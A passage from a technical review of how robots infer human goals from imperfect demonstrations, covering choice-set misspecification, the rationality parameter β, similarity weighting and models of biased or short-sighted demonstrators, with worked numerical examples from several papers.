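| 75% only | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the robot considers all five options, it infers that she wanted to spill, because three of the alternatives would have spilled less and only one would have spilled more. If it considers only the two options she could actually carry out, the same demonstration leads it to infer that she wanted to keep the coffee. Repeating the demonstration strengthens either conclusion. After three demonstrations, the odds are about 1,800 to 1 for spilling with the full set and 43 to 1 for keeping the coffee with the two-option set.

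The robot might also consider a narrow goal that gives a reward of 1 for spilling exactly 75 per cent and 0 for anything else. With all five options, the demonstration favours this goal over "keep the coffee" by 58 to 1, but with two options it does so by only 1.3 to 1. If the demonstration is one of the best options under some goal, its probability under that goal is at least 1 divided by the number of options. The Bayes factor for any rival over that goal therefore can't exceed the number of options, which is 2 in the second case. A small choice set thus limits how far one demonstration can favour a narrow goal over a broader one that also fits, so the prior matters more.

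### Building a choice set around the demonstration

A robot cannot easily learn a user's limits by waiting for her to show them, because she avoids the worst things she could do. Jonnavittula and Losey consider a user who can either tilt the cup or flip it over. With β = 5, the probability that she flips it at least once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29 per cent.

The robot therefore generates alternatives from the demonstrations themselves, in three ways. The first adds small random changes to the joystick inputs, as if the user's hand had slipped. The second looks for a similar trajectory that needs less total input, as if she had paid less attention. The third looks for a similar trajectory in which the inputs change as little as possible, since holding the joystick steady is easier than constantly adjusting it. In the last two, a weight λ sets how much similarity to give up for simplicity.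 Each alternative should take no more skill than the demonstration did. The denominator includes only these alternatives and the demonstrations. For the coffee arm, the simpler movements would spill more coffee than the user's demonstration did, so her demonstration becomes evidence that she was trying to keep the cup upright.

Jonnavittula and Losey tested the method on simulated users in four environments. In one, the user had to avoid lava but could not see far. In two others, the user balanced a pole or landed a spacecraft but could change inputs only at limited intervals. In the fourth, the user had to steer three cars but could control only one at a time. The method inferred users' goals from their flawed demonstrations across different levels of rationality. A robot that assumed users could do anything was more confident than one given their true choice set, while robots using the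 smaller sets were less confident.

In the user study, ten students controlled a seven-joint arm with a joystick that moved in only two dimensions. They gave three to five demonstrations of each of three tasks. In one, the arm had to rotate around an obstacle to drop rubbish into a bin behind it, but the students could control only the position of its hand. In another, they stacked a marker while the computer disturbed the arm's movements. In the coffee task, moving the arm across the table also tilted the cup. With the full choice set, the robot learned to reproduce the students' flawed demonstrations. The complete method did better than both this version and one with only the randomly disturbed alternatives. It gave the true reward a higher probability and produced nearly optimal movements. The students also rated it higher in a survey, and the differences were statistically significant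 (p < 0.01).

The result for random disturbances matters because other methods rely on them. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), for example, trains a reward model to score a demonstration above disturbed copies of it. But all three tasks in the user study prevented the students from showing what they wanted, so they are a good test of whether the robot can infer the goal despite a limitation. They do not show what happens when a skilled user tilts the cup on purpose. If she pours three quarters of the coffee into a second cup, a robot with the two-option set will still favour keeping the coffee over spilling it by 3.5 to 1.

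Jonnavittula and Losey also compare the worst cases mathematically, assuming that the user makes no mistakes and that no two trajectories have the same reward. The ties behind the size principle then cannot occur, and every likelihood is either 0 or 1. If the robot's choice set contains a better trajectory than the user could produce, the robot can rule out her true reward and become certain of a wrong one. If the set contains only trajectories she could produce, her choice is the best of them under her true reward, so the robot never rules that reward out. At worst, the set contains only the demonstration, every reward explains it equally well, and the robot learns nothing.

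A set with many options can still be uninformative about part of the task. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* notes that for some corrections to a robot's movement, all the alternatives end in the same place. The robot then can't learn from the person's choice where she wanted the movement to end. The three ways of generating alternatives also need tuning, and Jonnavittula and Losey acknowledge that the right combination may depend on the task.

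### Which errors in the choice set do most harm

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives an example unrelated to physical skill. A shopper buys expensive peanuts because she notices only their flashy packet. A robot that assumes she also considered a cheaper packet will infer that she likes flashy packaging and higher prices.

To compare different errors, the experiment simulated people crossing four grids of 400 squares, some of which contained lava. The robot knew how much each person valued reaching the goal but had to infer how she felt about lava and time spent on the way. Each person demonstrated the best route in her own choice set, and the robot interpreted it using a different set. The table shows regret averaged over 24 cases, where regret is how much less reward the robot earned than one that knew the person's choice set. In the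 table, "the best route" means the best in either set.

| Error in the robot's choice set | Could the person take the best route? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Omits some of her routes | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds routes she did not have | Yes | −0.04 |
| Omits some and adds others | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds routes she did not have | No | 0.228 |
| Omits some and adds others | No | 2.059 |

The first three averages are close to zero, and individual cases varied too much to show that any of these errors helps or hurts. The median regret was 0 for every type of error, so even the last one often did no harm. But the worst case for that error had a regret of 24.7, compared with 1.6 for the error in the row above.

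The largest losses occur when the robot's list includes better routes than the person could take and omits the worse ones she rejected. Her choice can then be the worst option on the list, so the robot infers the opposite of what she wants. Similarly, in the coffee example, if the robot drops the trajectory that spills everything from the full set but keeps those that spill less, the Bayes factor for spilling rises from 12 to 43.

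A single extra route can be enough to mislead the robot. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, but the robot's list also included one that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere. The robot treated that route as one she had rejected, so it misjudged her attitude to lava, with a regret of 0.666.

Freedman and colleagues prove that the average regret is zero if the person would choose the same option from either set and if swapping the two sets gives an equally likely case. The harm from one error then cancels the benefit of the opposite error. But if a robot always assumes people can do anything, its errors don't cancel this way, because they all go in the same direction.

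They suggest choosing a large set when in doubt, whereas Jonnavittula and Losey recommend a small one. The simulated results suggest that the better choice depends on the person. A large set is likely to include the bad options she rejected, which makes the most harmful error less likely. If she could have chosen the best option in the set, the additional options do no measurable harm. But the person with the joystick could not have chosen it, and for someone like her, average regret was 0.228 with a large set and 0.04 with a set containing only some of the things she could do, although the gap is modest for 24 cases per row.

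The two papers also disagree about confidence. In Freedman and colleagues' simulations, sets that were too small but contained the best option made the robot overconfident on average. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that small sets make it too cautious, but their proof excludes noise, which Freedman and colleagues' robot allows for. The simulated pattern cannot hold for every small set, because a robot that allows only one option never changes its initial beliefs.

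### Counting similar routes separately

Even a set containing only trajectories the person could perform can give a misleading answer, because the denominator counts every trajectory separately. Suppose she can go left or right around an obstacle, and both routes are equally good. The Boltzmann model gives each a probability of 0.5. If the modeller adds two more routes on the right that are almost identical to the existing one, the probability of going left drops to 0.25, although she has no new reason to go right.

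Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, correct for this by dividing each trajectory's weight by its total similarity to all the trajectories in the set, including itself:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′)

Here s(ξ, ξ′) is large when two trajectories have similar features, such as their distance from the obstacle, and close to 0 when their features are very different. In the example, each of the three routes on the right has its weight divided by 3, so going left keeps its probability of 0.5 and each route on the right has a probability of one sixth.

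To test the prediction, the researchers recruited 80 people online and excluded three who failed an attention check. One group saw one good route on each side, and 47.5 per cent of them went left. A second group, of 37 people, saw two extra routes on the right. The Boltzmann model predicted that 23 per cent of this group would go left, and the similarity model predicted 47.5 per cent. In fact 41 per cent did, which differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the similarity model's. This is good evidence against counting each route separately, but 37 people are too few to show that the extra routes had no effect.

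Near-duplicates also change how much a robot learns from a demonstration. Alternatives that resemble the demonstration score well under any reward that favours it. Each one adds to the denominator and lowers the demonstration's probability under that reward, so if there are many, the robot learns little. A demonstration with few similar alternatives has more influence, even if it is unusual only because an obstacle left little room around it. Bobu and colleagues simulated 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each model, and the robot inferred the true reward better when it used the model that had generated them. The correction therefore makes inference worse if people choose as the Boltzmann model predicts.

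In practice, robots can't sum over every possible trajectory, so they use a sample. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (2025) still calls finding a representative sample a key challenge. Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, keeping it close to the table, away from a laptop or away from their own bodies. They then repeated the inference with ten random samples of each size, from 10 to 1,000 trajectories. In the laptop task, the similarity model gave more consistent answers than the Boltzmann model with samples of up to 100, and the two were about equally consistent with 300 or more. But when the robot learned from all 12 people's demonstrations together, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. The researchers did not know the participants' true rewards, so consistency does not show which answers were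 right.

Another drawback of the correction is that the modeller has to decide which features make two trajectories similar and how close they must be to count as near-duplicates. A related correction exists for the reward models used to train language models. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that adding near-duplicate answers can significantly change the reward that the standard method learns from people's comparisons. They prove that giving less weight to similar answers prevents this.

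Similarity weighting does not remove the advantage of narrow goals in the cup example, though. If the robot treats the five shelf spots as duplicates, their combined weight falls, but the model still divides that weight equally among them. If the demonstrator makes no mistakes, each cup in the leftmost spot still favours the narrow goal by a factor of 5, or by 10 if the modeller divides the shelf into ten spots. With β = 2, the correction does reduce the factor per cup, from 2.56 to 1.70. The robot could avoid the problem by recording only that the cup went on the shelf, but then it could never learn that someone wanted a particular spot.

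## Assuming too much or too little noise

A robot with the right choice set must still assume how reliably the demonstrator picks the best option. Ghosal and colleagues note that earlier work often left the rationality parameter β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1, or used one fixed value for every kind of feedback. If the value is too high, the robot treats mistakes as intentional. If it is too low, the robot ignores much of the information in careful choices. Experiments suggest that assuming too much reliability usually does more harm than assuming too little, but they measure how well the robot performs or predicts, not whether it infers too narrow a goal.

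### A thousand rewards and five demonstrations

Ghosal and colleagues simulated people walking across a grid of 100 cells in four colours, with a goal in one corner. A reward function gives each colour a number, and the squares of the four numbers add up to 1. They allowed only 1,000 such reward functions so that they could calculate the posterior exactly. The robot saw five demonstrations and then followed the best policy for the posterior mean reward.

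They compared a robot that always assumed β = 1, one that knew the true value, and one that estimated it beforehand. The simulated person gave the third robot five demonstrations for each of four rewards it already knew, and the robot chose the β that made those 20 demonstrations most probable. It used four times as many demonstrations to estimate how careful she was as it did to infer her reward.

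When the simulated people were very careless, the robot that assumed β = 1 had much higher regret than the robot given an estimate of β, which did about as well as the robot that knew the true value. The default did little harm when people were more reliable than β = 1 implies. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend a low guess for anyone who can't estimate β accurately.

Assuming too low a β did hurt on a second measure, the squared error in the four colour values. Ghosal and colleagues point out that rewards with different numbers can lead to the same behaviour. Averaging probably contributes to the error too, because a robot that assumes a low β averages over more candidate rewards, and the mean of many rewards that point in different directions has smaller values than any one of them. Shrinking every value by the same proportion increases the error but leaves the best route unchanged.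 Assuming a low β can therefore be good enough for choosing a route but still lead the robot to misjudge how much the person cares.

### Three claims about a wrong β

Ghosal and colleagues support their advice with three propositions. In one, they argue that if a person never makes a mistake, her true reward is a maximum-likelihood answer whatever β the robot assumes, meaning that no other reward makes her choice more probable. This would make a low β safe even with a perfect demonstrator.

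The proof compares only the numerators of the Boltzmann formula, although the denominators also depend on the reward. In the cup example, a person who would accept any of the five shelf spots makes a perfect choice when she uses the leftmost one. At β = 2, that choice has a probability of 0.18 under her own broad goal and 0.45 under the narrow goal. The proposition can also fail without ties. If using any other spot lowers her reward by 0.2, the leftmost is her only best choice, but at β = 5 the narrow goal makes it 2.4 times as probable as her own goal does. The proposition holds at β = 0, where every reward gives her choice the same probability, and as β approaches infinity if her option was the only best one. Between those extremes, a low β reduces the advantage of a false narrow goal but does not remove it.

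Another proposition is that the robot becomes more confident as the assumed β rises. When options are tied, all the added confidence can go to the narrow goal. With equal priors, one cup in the leftmost spot gives the narrow goal a probability of 61 per cent at β = 1, 72 per cent at β = 2 and 83 per cent at β = 5.

Confidence doesn't always rise steadily with β, either. As the earlier convenience example showed, when the other spots take more effort to reach, a very high β weakens the evidence for the narrow goal again. The prior matters too. A robot that starts at 5:1 in favour of the broad goal ends up at even odds after one cup if it assumes no noise, which leaves it less certain than it would be at β = 0.

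The remaining proposition is that if a person mistakenly chooses an option worse than her best one by an amount d, the likelihood of that choice under her true reward is at most exp(−βd). This bound shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. For example, if someone with the broad goal leaves a cup on the table, the probability of that choice under her goal is 5.4 per cent at β = 1 and 0.13 per cent at β = 5.

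How much harm this does depends on the other candidate goals. Under the leftmost-spot goal, putting the cup on the table is also a mistake, so both likelihoods shrink together and their ratio never exceeds 5. But if the robot also considers the goal "the cup in exactly this place on the table", the slip counts as a success under that goal. One such slip then favours the false goal over the true one by 4.3 to 1 at β = 1, 19 to 1 at β = 2 and about 700 to 1 at β = 5. A robot that overestimates the demonstrator's reliability can therefore infer a narrow goal from a single mistake if one of its candidate goals fits that mistake.

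### The effect of more demonstrations

The harm from a wrong β also depends on how many demonstrations the robot sees. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) tested this with a method that approximates the posterior over action values and derives the posterior over rewards from it. They paired every true β with every assumed β, using four values that ranged from random behaviour to near-perfect choice. They gave the learner 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations and repeated the test with 30 random seeds.

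Bajgar and colleagues compared how much probability the demonstrator and the learner each gave to the best action in situations outside the demonstrations. With little data, the learner did best when it deliberately underestimated β, treating the demonstrator as less reliable than it was. With more data, the assumed β accounted for more of the variation in the results. They describe this as a regularising effect, which limits how closely a learner fits its data, and report that it became more pronounced as the data grew. Overall, they found it better to underestimate reliability slightly than to overestimate it.

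It makes sense that a lower β would help a learner that is too confident after one demonstration, because it leaves more weight on the prior. But if the prior, the true β and the calculation are all correct, assuming a wrong β cannot improve predictions on average when they are scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. The benefit may therefore come from approximations in the method, a mismatch in the prior or the use of a different score, and it doesn't show that a robot with an exact posterior should assume a β below the true one.

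A learner can be overconfident even with the right β, so an overly concentrated posterior does not always mean that the assumed β is too high. In the same paper, Bajgar and colleagues gave each method five short demonstrations on 100 random grids, along with the true value, β = 2. The 90 per cent intervals from AVRIL, an earlier approximation, contained a state's true reward only 52 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the new method.

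### Which way a wrong β moves the goal

Regret and the probability of the best action don't show whether an inferred goal is too narrow or too broad. A learner that wrongly infers that only red squares are rewarded could have the same regret as one that wrongly infers that both red and blue squares are rewarded. The cup example can show the direction of the error, at least for two goals.

Suppose the robot considers only the leftmost-spot goal and the whole-shelf goal, and the person is Boltzmann-rational but with a different β from the one the robot assumes. The table shows the factor by which each cup multiplies the odds for the narrow goal, as a geometric mean over all the places she might put the cup. A factor above 1 therefore means that the robot will eventually settle on the narrow goal.

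| The person's real goal and β | Robot assumes β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leftmost spot, β = 1 | 1.13 | 1.29 | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Leftmost spot, β = 2 | 1.24 | 1.57 | 1.40 | 0.44 |
| Whole shelf, β = 2 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.004 |

If the robot underestimates the demonstrator's reliability, it still reaches the right answer in these cases, but more slowly. Greatly overestimating her reliability can lead it to conclude that she has the broad goal when she wants the leftmost spot. If her true reliability is β = 2, she puts 24 per cent of her cups elsewhere on the shelf. A robot that assumes β = 10 divides the odds for the narrow goal by about 4,400 for each of those cups, and the cups she puts in the leftmost spot don't raise the odds enough to offset this.

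When the robot has seen only a few cups, overestimating the person's reliability can push it toward the narrow goal. If someone with the broad goal happens to use the leftmost spot three times, the robot gives the narrow goal odds of 107:1 at β = 5 but only 4:1 at β = 1. Later, the same overestimate makes the robot treat occasional slips as stronger evidence for a broad goal than they are.

Nearly random behaviour is an exception to the long-run pattern. A person with the broad goal and a β of 0.1 misses the shelf 47.5 per cent of the time. If the robot assumes β = 2, it expects fewer misses from someone with a large target, so a typical cup multiplies the odds for the narrow goal by 1.10. If it assumes β = 5, the factor is 0.58, because the robot gives more weight to cups placed elsewhere on the shelf. So even for two simple goals, a wrong β does not always favour the narrow one.

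### Why choices can't reveal β by themselves

One solution would be to estimate β from the demonstrations. But doubling β has the same effect on choices as doubling every reward. For two actions in the same state, the Boltzmann formula gives

ln(P(a) / P(b)) = β × (Q(a) − Q(b))

Suppose the robot watches for years and finds that the person uses one place 7.4 times as often as another. The natural logarithm of 7.4 is about 2, so β times the difference in value is about 2, but the robot can't tell whether β is 2 and the difference 1, or β is 1 and the difference 2. The ratio of two differences does not depend on β, so the robot can still learn, for example, that she cares three times as much about avoiding a broken cup as about saving a minute.

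The scale of the inferred reward makes no difference if the robot only has to choose the best action, but it matters when the robot weighs that reward against something measured on another scale, such as its own energy use, or reuses an estimate of β in a new task.

Limiting the size of rewards removes part of the ambiguity. If every place is worth between 0 and 1, the difference in the example can't exceed 1, so β must be at least 2. But β could also be 20, with a difference of 0.1. Ghosal and colleagues fixed the size exactly by requiring the squared colour values to add up to 1. This determines β, but the estimate applies only to rewards on that scale.

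Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied groups of simulated agents that each care about their own reward and, to some extent, about the others' rewards. They limited each agent's own reward to between 0 and 1, gave β an exponential prior and averaged over its possible values. In this model, an agent's altruism is the weight it puts on other agents' rewards relative to its own. Multiplying all the rewards by the same number doesn't change that weight, so the robot can learn it without knowing the absolute scale of the rewards.

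In games with three players and 512 states, one of Villin and Dimitrakakis's methods estimated altruism from a single group of agents with an error of 0.059, where random guessing would have an error of 1. A competing method had an error of 0.855, even though it was given the true β. The methods differed in other ways too, but the comparison shows that a method can estimate altruism well without being given β. The more accurate method used 200 recordings of 1,000 steps each, so its result is weak evidence about learning from a few demonstrations. Villin and Dimitrakakis measured errors in altruism, rewards and behaviour, but these measures don't show whether the inferred goals were too narrow.

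Even when the robot knows β, it learns little about the strength of a preference if the person's choices are either very random or almost perfect. At β = 0.1, a person picks the better of two options 52 per cent of the time if their values differ by 1, and 55 per cent of the time if they differ by 2. At β = 10, she picks it more than 99.99 per cent of the time in both cases. The robot could tell the two cases apart from a modest number of choices only at intermediate values of β, such as β = 1, where the figures are 73 and 88 per cent.

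### Measuring mistakes on a known task

The robot can remove this ambiguity by measuring the person's mistakes on a task whose goal is already known. Suppose it asks her to put 20 cups in the leftmost of ten spots, with a point for each cup placed there, and she succeeds nine times. That success rate of 45 per cent corresponds to β = 2. If she had succeeded seven or eleven times, the estimate would have been 1.6 or 2.4, so even 20 cups leave some uncertainty.

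The result also depends on how much a point matters to her. If getting a cup to the right place at home matters twice as much to her as a point, she should make fewer mistakes there, and a robot that assigns success a reward of 1 should use β = 4 instead of 2. Calibration also assumes that the known task is as difficult as the real one.

Ghosal and colleagues tried calibration with seven people, each of whom gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five colour rewards. For the comparisons, participants saw two recorded routes and had unlimited time to choose the better one. For the demonstrations, they steered a dot through the grid with the arrow keys at six steps a second. If they didn't press a key in time, the dot kept sliding in its last direction. Participants could see a score and a list of the colour values, so they knew exactly which reward they were meant to pursue.

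To test each of the five rewards, the robot estimated β from the person's data on the other four. Compared with assuming β = 1, the estimate led to significantly better results from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but not from comparisons (p = 0.34), where people made few mistakes. Each of the seven participants contributed five tests, so the 35 tests are not independent and the p-value for demonstrations may overstate the evidence. The study also doesn't show how well calibration works when people pursue their own goals. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that giving someone a known reward can be difficult in practice and suggest that a robot could instead estimate β while averaging over the possible rewards.

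The largest benefit came when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to ask for (p = 0.0001). In simulations, demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when people were reliable but less informative when people were careless, even if they were equally careless at both. A careless person who is free to do anything may do something irrelevant to what the robot needs to learn, but a comparison can limit her to two options that differ in a useful way. A robot that overestimates her reliability may therefore keep asking for demonstrations when comparisons would be more informative.

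### A separate β for each feature

People can be careful about one part of a task and careless about another. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give the example of someone showing a robot arm how to carry coffee across a table. She wants the cup kept upright and well away from a laptop, but she concentrates on keeping it upright and doesn't control its distance from the laptop. If the robot used a single low β for the whole demonstration, it would discount the care she takes with the cup, and if it used a single high β, it would infer that she doesn't mind coffee near the laptop.

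Their model gives each feature its own β:

P(ξ | θ, β) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(ξ))

Here φᵢ(ξ) is the total of feature i along the trajectory ξ, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how consistently she attends to it. Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects her behaviour, so each feature now has its own ambiguity about scale. If the product for the laptop feature is close to zero, she may not care about the laptop, or she may care a great deal but not have been paying attention. If she does care and the robot assumes she doesn't, it infers a goal that is too broad and allows routes she would have rejected.

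To find neglected features, Merker and colleagues compare how much each feature varies between demonstrations with how much it varies between simulated demonstrations that either pursue or ignore it. The robot then says which feature it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations that concentrate on it. When learning the reward, it assigns that feature a low β in the original demonstrations and a high one in the new ones.

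In simulation, a robot arm started with ten demonstrations that ignored one of four relevant features. It recovered the reward better when it asked about the feature this method identified than when it asked about random features. The score was the true reward of the 20 trajectories that the learned reward rated highest. This score measures performance rather than narrowness, so a goal that omits a feature can still score well. When the demonstrations ignored the cup's height above the table, the score was high from the start, apparently because attending to the other three features also kept the cup at a good height.

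Twelve people then taught a real robot arm in three ways. They gave new demonstrations without guidance, after watching the robot's current behaviour, or after the robot had named the feature it was unsure about. The robot always named the right feature, so the study didn't test whether it could identify that feature itself. Normalised reward rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 when participants had only watched the robot. Both falls differed significantly from the rise.

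Most of the advantage depended on using separate values of β, which let the robot adjust its noise model to what people had been attending to. When the robot gave all features equal weight, even the demonstrations for a named feature lowered the reward by 0.017. When it used the separate values in all three conditions, the differences between the conditions were no longer significant. The request still affected what people did, since they reported concentrating on the named feature and varied more on the others.

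A feature can vary little even when the person does not care about it, though. She may always carry the cup at the same height out of habit, or because the table has nothing to lift it over, and in either case she will look as if she is controlling the height. The simulated demonstrators used for comparison either pursued a feature or ignored it, and had no such habits. The robot would therefore have no reason to ask about the height, and could learn a narrower goal than hers.

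## Demonstrators whose mistakes follow a pattern

A person who wants to give up smoking but smokes every day makes the same mistake each time. The Boltzmann model allows for mistakes but assumes they are independent. With β = 2, the model predicts that someone who values a day without cigarettes 1 unit more than a day with them will smoke on only 12 per cent of days, while someone with the opposite preference will smoke on 88 per cent. After one week of daily smoking, the odds under the model are about 1.2 million to 1 that she wants to smoke. A lower β only increases the number of days needed to reach those odds.

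To avoid it, a robot needs a model of the pattern in her mistakes. Such models can work well, but the robot can't tell from the behaviour it observes which model is right.

### Lunch at the wrong restaurant

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, studied repeated mistakes that come from false beliefs and from preferences that change as a temptation gets closer. Their simulated agents look for lunch by walking through a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain.

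An agent called Alice takes the shortest route to the café but stops on the way to eat at the farther of two doughnut shops. A constant preference doesn't explain this, because she would have gone to the nearer shop if she had wanted a doughnut all along, and kept walking if she had always wanted the café. Hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, can explain both her route and her stop. The table shows how this works if k = 1, a doughnut is worth 4 and lunch at the café is worth 7.

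| | Nearer doughnut shop | Doughnut shop on the way | Café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps from the start | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Value to Alice at the start | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Value one step before the second doughnut shop | (behind her) | 2.00 | 1.75 |

Alice sets off for the café because it has the highest value at the start, but changes her mind on the way. Evans and colleagues call her naive because she does not foresee the change. Beth, a sophisticated agent, knows that she would end up with a doughnut if she took the direct route. The doughnut is worth 0.44 to her now, while taking a 12-step detour to the café is worth 0.54, so she takes the detour.

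Evans and colleagues built a Bayesian model that infers an agent's preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise together. From Alice's route, the model inferred that she was either very noisy or naive. If she was naive, the café had to be worth more to her than the doughnut, but not much more. With the distances in the table, the café's value must be above 5.5 for her to set off towards it and below 8 for her to stop for the doughnut on the way.

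In another test, an agent ate doughnuts on two outings and reached the café on a third, by the long route. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. A version without time inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise. The goal it wrongly inferred is a separate one, neither broader nor narrower than the right one. Of 50 people who saw the same three outings, 54 per cent thought that she preferred the café. Evans and colleagues take this as agreement with their model, but a split that close to even could easily arise by chance. The split does suggest that people don't simply count visits.

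Beth's detour could also mean that she wanted noodles, found the shop closed and settled for the café. A robot that assumes she knew about the closure can't consider this explanation and will conclude that she wanted the café. When Evans and colleagues asked people to explain the routes without saying what the agents knew, false beliefs and ordinary preferences were more popular explanations than temptation. Another 120 people, who knew that the agent was well informed and had already seen it choose the café, rated temptation highest for the same route.

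False beliefs can also make a goal look narrower than it is. Suppose a woman would accept a cup anywhere on her shelf but wrongly believes that only the left end is secure. She puts every cup at that end, and a robot that assumes she knows the whole shelf is secure will infer that she wants cups only there.

Procrastination can make a person's goal look broader than it is. In the essay *Model mis-specification and inverse reinforcement learning* (2017), Steinhardt and Evans simulate someone who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. After six days of waiting, a model that allowed for noise but not hyperbolic discounting gave a very high probability that the finished paper was worth less to her than the effort. That inferred goal is too broad because it accepts outcomes in which the paper is never written. When she did the work, the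 model's estimate returned almost to its starting point, because the model could explain the whole sequence only as very noisy behaviour. A model that also allowed for discounting never gave a high probability that she didn't care.

### Biases as changes to one equation

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared many biases by writing each as a change to the Bellman equation, which an optimal planner uses to calculate the value V of each state s:

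V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (r + γV(s′))

The planner chooses the action a that maximizes the sum over possible next states s′, where r is the reward for the step and γ is the discount factor.

| Part of the equation | Change | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Replace it with a Boltzmann average | Random mistakes |
| Probabilities P | Exaggerate the likeliest outcomes | Illusion of control |
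| Probabilities P | Give more weight to good outcomes | Optimism |
| Reward r | Shrink large amounts and add weight to losses | Loss aversion |
| Discount factor γ | Lower it, or look only h steps ahead | Short-sightedness |

Chan and colleagues simulated people with these biases in 20 random environments, each with ten states, two actions and 64 candidate rewards. They scored the robot by its log loss, the negative natural log of the probability it gave to the true reward, so lower is better. A robot that ignored the demonstrations and gave all 64 rewards equal probability would score 4.16. A robot that wrongly assumed a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 10 could do worse than that.

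In a small example, a nearby square is worth 1 to a walker, and a distant square is worth either 0 or 4, with equal prior probability. She looks only a few steps ahead, so she always goes to the near square. Her trips carry no information about the distant one, and if a robot knows this, its log loss stays at 0.69. Another robot assumes that she considered both squares and chose with β = 1. Under that assumption, she would go to the near square 73 per cent of the time if the distant one were worth 0, but only 5 per cent of the time if it were worth 4. One trip therefore gives odds of 15 to 1 that the distant square is worthless to her. Averaged over the two possibilities, this robot's log loss is 1.4 after one trip and 4.1 after three. If the distant square is worth 4, the robot infers too narrow a goal, because it leaves out the square she values most.

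A robot that correctly models a person's short-sightedness can learn more from her than from a rational person. In one of Chan and colleagues' gridworlds, a rational person walks around a hole to a reward of 4, whether a smaller reward elsewhere is worth 0 or 1. A person who plans only five steps ahead goes to the smaller reward if it is worth 1. Only the short-sighted person's route shows whether she values the smaller reward.

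Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation. A driver wanted to merge into a lane between two slower cars. The robot was given the number of steps ahead she planned and four candidate weights for how much she cared about keeping up her speed. The last column converts the log loss into a typical (geometric mean) probability for the true weight. That probability started at 25 per cent.

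| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Probability of the true weight |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged similarly under all four weights, so the robot learned almost nothing. Drivers with shorter horizons left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise. The results match what the robot would learn if two of the four weights led to overtaking when drivers planned three steps ahead, and one weight led to different behaviour from the other three when they planned five.

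In the random environments, every bias except the one based on loss aversion had at least one strength at which the robot learned more than it did from a rational person. Optimism gave the best result. But Chan and colleagues picked the best strength of each bias after seeing the results, so the comparison doesn't show that these biases typically help. The advantage grew with the length of the demonstrations.

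The proof about Boltzmann choice shows why length matters. If β is known, a robot can infer how strongly a person prefers one option to another from the exact frequency of her errors, which it could never do from a perfect chooser's behaviour. However, the robot needs to observe many choices to measure that frequency. With β = 1, three choices of the better option in a row are only 1.75 times as likely when the options differ in value by 2 as when they differ by 1.

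The robot may not need an exact model of the bias. In many simulations, a robot that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann choice. It also did better when it confused a low discount factor with a limit on how many steps the person looked ahead. However, the people were all simulated, and each had only one bias.

### Inferring goals from failed plans

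A person can also fail because she stops planning too soon. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models someone who can examine only a limited number of situations while searching for a plan. The limit varies at random and averages 38 under the main settings. She usually examines situations that seem close to her goal. When she reaches the limit, she carries out a promising partial plan, then searches again at the end of it.

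Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the method on a game in which a player wants one of three gems in a maze with locked doors. Each key opens only one door. In one example, the player needs to collect two keys to reach the blue gem, but she uses her first key on the nearest door and gets stuck. A method that assumes people's goals always remain achievable can't explain this. The planning model rules out the red gem when she walks past its door. It identifies the blue gem as her goal when she opens the first door on the way there, since someone who plans only a few moves ahead might well make that mistake.

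In another game, the player turns back for a key she had missed. Bayesian IRL with Boltzmann noise kept favouring the yellow gem even then, because its noise model assigns a fairly high probability to people undoing their own moves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also asked eight people to infer the goal in ten games, six of which contained detours or failures. The planning model's probabilities correlated with the average human judgement at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for Bayesian IRL. Eight people are only enough for a pilot study, and agreement with them does not prove that the inferred goals were correct.

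In a larger set of simulated games, the planning model ranked the right gem first in 74 per cent of games a quarter of the way through, compared with 44 per cent for Bayesian IRL. Three quarters of the way through, IRL was slightly ahead, with 80 per cent to 74. Both methods had an advantage, because this version of IRL received the recorded routes beforehand to help it calculate values, and the planning model had also generated the imperfect games. In games played by five real people, the planning model ranked the right gem first 79 per cent of the time at the three-quarter mark. The only candidate goals were the three gems, so the methods could pick the wrong gem but not a narrower or broader goal.

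### Why behaviour does not separate goals from mistakes

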